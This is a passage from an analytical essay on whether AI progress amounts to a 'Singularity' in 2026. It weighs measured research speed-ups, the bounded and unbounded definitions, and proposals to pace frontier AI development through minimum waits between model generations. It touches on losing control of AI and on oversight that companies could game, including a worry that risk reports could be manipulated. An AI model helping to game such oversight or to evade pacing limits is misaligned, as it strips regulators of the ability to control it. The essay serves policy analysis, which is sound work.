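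The feedback loop should appear first in AI companies' own research, where the figures depend heavily on what people measure. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers at the company had earlier reported being only about four times as productive. As with papers, it is easy to produce many more lines of code without a matching gain in results.

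Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. If Claude's share took no human time and the rest went no faster, people would finish all the work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35. Russell could fairly say this is far from a runaway process. But a quarter of the work is arguably already a "significant fraction", about a year and a half before the date Altman had given for OpenAI.

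On narrow tasks, the gains are much larger. Shivam reports that in an Anthropic test of speeding up AI training code, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, whereas a skilled person made it about four times faster. On an open-ended safety problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible score, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

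AI systems did much worse when they had to invent a method. In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. The 52-fold result is therefore weak evidence that AI now does research 52 times as well as people, or even 13 times.

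Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These shares depend on what authors choose to disclose, but they suggest that most mathematicians had not yet changed how they worked when the most famous problems began to be solved.

It is too early for a large multiplier to appear in the final results of laboratory science and medicine. A five-year drug trial that began this autumn would end in late 2031. Physicists also have to wait for experiments before they can choose between theories. Even theoretical progress has been uneven. Defector's essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

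Economic statistics show even less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is good evidence that ordinary economic life has not sped up anywhere near a thousandfold, but weak evidence about the rate of discovery, because businesses took decades to turn computers into higher productivity.

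### Does one number for "knowledge" make sense?

Suppose mathematics makes up 2% of all research and runs 70 times faster while other fields keep their current speed. If the findings simply add up, research as a whole runs 2.4 times faster. For research as a whole to run a thousand times faster with no speedup in other fields, mathematics would have to run about 50,000 times faster.

If instead each project spends 2% of its time on mathematics and has to do its steps in order, making that part 70 times faster speeds up the project by only 2%. The 2% figure is also arbitrary. Weighting fields by the number of researchers, by spending or by how much each discovery matters to people would each give a different number.

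An average over the measurable fields will tend to overstate the speed-up of science as a whole. *Q* observes that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work on its qualities, and that a single number is generally available only where answers are easy to check. AI systems also learn fastest there. Chess programs are an exception, since they are easy to measure but had not improved any faster by August.

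AI companies may be making discoveries about algorithms that they don't publish, so the public record could understate how fast AI research is moving.

A single multiplier for knowledge is therefore a poor measure in 2026. It would combine a seventyfold rise in solutions to famous problems with no clear change in other fields, and the result would depend mostly on the weights. Multipliers for particular fields are much more informative, if whoever reports them says what they counted. No serious measure shows a thousandfold Singularity in any field. With a lower threshold of ten, there is a partial Singularity in mathematics. Aaronson's "unevenly distributed" describes this quite well, although he didn't propose a threshold.

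### Can rising growth rates show that progress is heading to infinity?

A rate of discovery 70 times the old rate is finite, so it can't satisfy the unbounded definition directly. Recent progress could still fit that definition if it is the early part of a curve that diverges.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, cautioned in Live Science's article that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. People in 1970 or 1990 could also have felt they were at a turning point. We therefore can't use that feeling to tell an exponential from a curve that reaches infinity.

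Measuring how fast growth is speeding up would be better, but even perfect measurements would not be enough to show whether the curve reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this is a "global property" of the growth law, so it depends on how growth behaves at all the levels of capability that nobody has reached yet. Faster growth over one range can offset slower growth over another, and vice versa.

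On the earlier curve with r = 2, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 20, capability reaches a million about ten and a half minutes before the end. Nearly twenty years of error-free measurements up to that point would fit two outcomes equally well. If the same law continues to hold, capability becomes infinite at year 20. If growth becomes exponential at that point instead, capability doubles about every seven minutes from then on and never becomes infinite.

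Slow growth doesn't rule out a later rise to infinity either. Capability could grow linearly for a century and then diverge because someone discovers a stronger form of feedback.

The Navier–Stokes problem is a good comparison because it is also about whether something that starts out smooth can become infinite in a finite time. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's solution shows that a fluid can do this under a smooth outside force. A computer simulation could not have settled the question, since it can follow a fluid only through finite speeds. Settling it required a proof about the equations, and nobody has equations for AI progress that are as trustworthy.

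Release dates of AI models show how easily a trend can mislead. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes showing that Claude Opus 4 came 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, and that Anthropic's next two frontier models followed after gaps of 186 and 73 days. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. The actual gaps in 2026 have averaged about 60 days.

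A release is not exactly a generation in Ord's sense, and companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. But the pattern is what we would expect if the time needed to build a successor shrinks quickly and then reaches a minimum. Infinite growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero, so this pattern is mild evidence against it. The pattern is not evidence for or against a large gain from each generation.

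Capability measures have risen fast, but they don't settle the question. METR's time horizon went from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings, in about two years. Those two points alone can't distinguish an exponential from a double exponential or a curve that reaches infinity next year.

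### What would count as evidence?

For the bounded definition, the most convincing evidence would be a multiplier above a thousand on a large set of problems that people outside the AI companies had chosen and weighted beforehand. The multiplier would have to hold for perhaps a year, in experimental fields as well as in mathematics. A hundred problems would be far too few, because even with a baseline of one solution a year, a year at a thousand times that rate would require a thousand problems of similar importance.

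It would count against the prediction of a thousandfold speed-up if the multiplier stayed near 70 for years while plenty of good problems remained open, or if a laboratory science still moved at its old pace long after AI systems had taken over its thinking. A drop in the number of problems solved would be little evidence either way if it happened because mathematicians had run out of good problems to pose.

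Several more half-years of data could show whether mathematics has jumped to a new steady rate or is still accelerating, but djbinder's list has too few problems to provide that data. If the count doubled from 32 to 64 in the next six months, at most four problems would be left for the six months after that.

Under the unbounded definition, the evidence would be a series of AI generations, each built mainly by the one before, that take less and less time. If the first took six months, the second three and the third six weeks, with gains that didn't shrink, a curve that goes to infinity would describe recent progress better than an exponential. Even then, this would show only that progress looks as if it is going to infinity. If the pattern continued, the sixth generation would take less than six days, and that might be as short as a generation can get.

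If generation times stopped shrinking, that would be evidence against divergence, though a later breakthrough could always shorten them again. Specific predictions are easier to refute, as happened with the date in *Doomsday*. A claim that progress will become infinite at some unstated date can't be refuted this way, and no record of past progress could confirm it.

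## What does each definition imply for planning and policy?

Governments have to plan before anyone knows which kind of curve progress is following. Under the bounded definition, they can calculate total progress by multiplying speed by duration. A thousandfold speed-up lasting a year and a tenfold speed-up lasting a century both produce a thousand years of progress at the human pace, but institutions would have much less time to adapt to the first. The century would include 25 US presidential elections, and most of the people in charge at the end would have grown up with the new technology, whereas the same officials would probably be in office throughout the single year.

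| Time that passes | Progress at 10 times human speed | Progress at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20 months | 164 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| A four-year term of office | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| Twelve years of school | 120 years | 12,000 years |

At tenfold speed, a four-year presidential term would contain as much progress as the four decades since the mid-1980s. A law that took a year to pass would be the equivalent of ten years late by today's pace, a harmful delay but one with precedents. At a thousandfold, officials could rarely respond with new legislation. They would have to rely on powers they already held and on rules that take effect automatically once a threshold is crossed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another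 tree.

Faster progress also widens the gap between rivals. If research ran at ten times human speed, a company three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at human speed. At a thousand times, it would be behind by 250 years. Ord expects such a gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### The accelerated decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI will probably drive a century of progress in under a decade, ask readers to imagine everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In that decade, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the United States bombs Hiroshima early in 1927, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.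 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

At a thousandfold, the whole crisis would last 19 minutes and the war just over two days.

If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would follow the same course in less time. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for less of each day. People would be awake for an hour and forty minutes a day to match a tenfold speed-up, and for one minute a day to match a thousandfold one.

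MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all these problems to superintelligent AI, though they accept that AI advisers might help a great deal. Some problems will arrive before trustworthy advisers do, and some solutions work only in advance. An agreement to share power, for instance, is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will hold it.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making the people who control advanced AI accountable. It recommends that governments remove rules that stop them from using AI, and that developers build tools for negotiation and decision-making before anyone urgently needs them. It also calls for work to start now on laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space, and on explaining the intelligence explosion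 to the people who will have to respond to it.

Nobody in 1925 could have drafted sensible rules for nuclear weapons or the internet. This is a stronger objection to early laws for space than to the general measures, since dispersed power and quicker decisions would also help with problems nobody has foreseen. If discovery ran at ten times human speed, a government could still correct a bad early rule within a term of office, but at a thousand times it would have to rely on whatever it had prepared.

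### Planning for an infinity

Taken literally, the unbounded reading seems to leave nothing to plan, because no institution can adapt to an infinite amount of progress in a finite time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* comes close to this position. It predicts that AI will shorten the innovation timeline from months "to literally seconds", that the development of advanced models "will be instantaneous", and that people may be unable to understand or influence the result. If so, governments can act usefully only beforehand. However, rounds of improvement that took one second each would bring enormous but finite change, and training a leading model still takes months.

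Other people dismiss the whole subject because the definition involves infinite growth. Szabo argued that physics turns every such curve into an S-curve, and Ord notes that even Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic was "flirting with the idea of the singularity" and that he saw little cause for concern, adding that things might or might not speed up. That possible speed-up is what matters for policy, and an argument against infinite growth doesn't rule it out. Ord warns that AI research at ten times the human-only pace would bring many of the dangers even if the curve kept its present shape.

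A defender of diverging models would say that both groups take the infinity too literally. Ord suggests reading it as physicists read infinities in their models, as a sign of where the model must fail. On this reading, some assumption that holds today will fail by the date of infinity, though planners can't tell from the date which one.

In the worked example with r = 2, capability becomes infinite at year 20, and progress passes a thousand times its starting rate less than eight months before then. Whether growth continues to infinity affects only those last months, so a planner who expects growth without limit and one who expects a thousandfold speed-up should do much the same things for the first 19 years.

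The two definitions would need different legal triggers. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that a curve like this can look as if it is heading for infinity when it isn't. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in the first year and still be finite at every later date. A regulator who watched for a tenfold rise would act in the eighth month, but one who waited for proof that capability was heading for infinity would never act.

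### Measuring and limiting speed

Capability can become infinite only if generation times shrink rapidly towards zero, so Ord proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He is most interested in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and the later stage in which it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

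Such reports would be useful under either definition. If the time from one pretrained model to the next fell from 90 days to 45 and then to 22, regulators would see the acceleration before its products reached the public. If it stayed at 60 days, that loop could not be speeding up without limit. But AI progress depends on many loops, some lasting decades and others seconds, so a single reported figure could leave out the loop that was speeding up. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to get reports on a different quantity, the share of these loops that companies have automated.

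Slowing AI development would take more than reporting. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that nobody can predict exactly how much automated research will speed up progress, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

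thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, who used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. The engine would make the car about 150 times faster, so the fear in this analogy is of a large but finite multiple.

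Another commentator in the same post did not know how to measure the speed limit. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks people will lose control of AI on the current path, also wants a cap on the rate of progress but knows no good way to set one. A legal cap requires the same choices as the bounded definition, since someone has to pick a unit, a baseline and a period. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the unit that made them look slow.

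Amodei's proposals partly avoid this problem. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow their gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and promised that "progress will still seem fast". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. Another element would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

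Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposed restriction on frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use such a model to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that companies could still use the new model for safety work. People who disagree about how to measure intelligence can still agree on when 60 days have passed, but someone has to decide which models are significantly more capable.

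### What a 60-day wait would rule out

If every round of improvement includes at least 60 days of waiting, at most six rounds fit into a year. Only a finite number of rounds can then finish by any given date, so by Ord's theorem that loop cannot make capability infinite, however large each gain is. Any enforced minimum wait has this effect, even one day.

A required wait between rounds doesn't rule out a large multiplier, because it doesn't limit how much each round can speed up research. Six rounds that each made research 3.2 times faster would make it a thousand times faster within a year. With a 90-day wait and four rounds, each round would have to make research about 5.6 times faster to reach the same total. Both would be very large gains for a single round.

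The rule keeps capability from reaching infinity only if it covers every improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company could make a long series of small upgrades, none "significantly greater" than the last, without ever having to wait. In theory, even small and shrinking upgrades can take capability to infinity if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The rule might also not cover faster chips, better software around an existing model, laboratories in other countries, or safety research that happens to make models more capable.

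Hardly anyone expects literal infinity, so the delay caused by the wait matters more in practice. Lifland modelled this delay on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout, the modelled delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues meanwhile.

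All these estimates are very uncertain, but they are small compared with what Amodei had hoped for in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and two months is at most a sixth of that extra time.

### Too weak, or a gift to the biggest companies?

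Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He also thinks the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban any AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

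David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the plan from the other side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

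According to Diario TI, Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If lawmakers exempt these models, they leave a way to avoid the wait, but including them makes Sacks's complaint more accurate.

Even a sincere company may be the wrong one to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good argument against letting the industry set the pace, but a weaker one against setting it by law. Amodei also says that self-regulation isn't enough.

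Voluntary measures are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research during the 14-day wait. Evaluators with real access could check both, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* doubts that companies are giving outside evaluators all the access they promised, and worries that a company could game its risk reports without much difficulty if it decided to.

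Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China. A minimum wait between AI generations in one country does not prevent shorter generation times in another.

VandeHei and Allen describe a memo in which OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, instead of on how fast it improves. A permanent limit of this kind would prevent infinite capability as surely as a minimum wait would. It would do less to limit the multiplier, since a company could run millions of copies of a system just under the limit. The memo's limits would not be permanent, however, because a company could cross each threshold after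 proving its safeguards.

### Is the word worth keeping?

Lawmakers could adopt any of these measures without using the word "Singularity", which the July statement doesn't contain. Ord thinks futurists often use it with "an almost mystical undertone". He prefers "singular growth" for any modelled curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Other terms specify what is growing, which "Singularity" doesn't. Ord distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become smarter, from an "efficiency explosion", in which equally smart systems need less and less computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly use separate names for explosive growth in AI, in technology and in industry.

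Narrower terms can be vague too. Amodei complains that people treat recursive self-improvement as all or nothing, although AI companies have used models for small parts of it for years. "Singular growth" also leaves out what mattered most to Vinge, the arrival of minds greater than ours. Vinge knew the name "Singularity" had faults but had no clearly better one to offer. Readers who want to follow the argument from Ulam to Altman will have to search for that word.

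"Singularity" still works well enough as the name of a subject, but it would be a poor legal term. A court could not enforce a ban on causing a Singularity, but it could enforce a rule that no company may improve its models more than ten times as fast as it did in 2025, as measured over any six months by a stated set of tests, although lawyers would dispute the tests.
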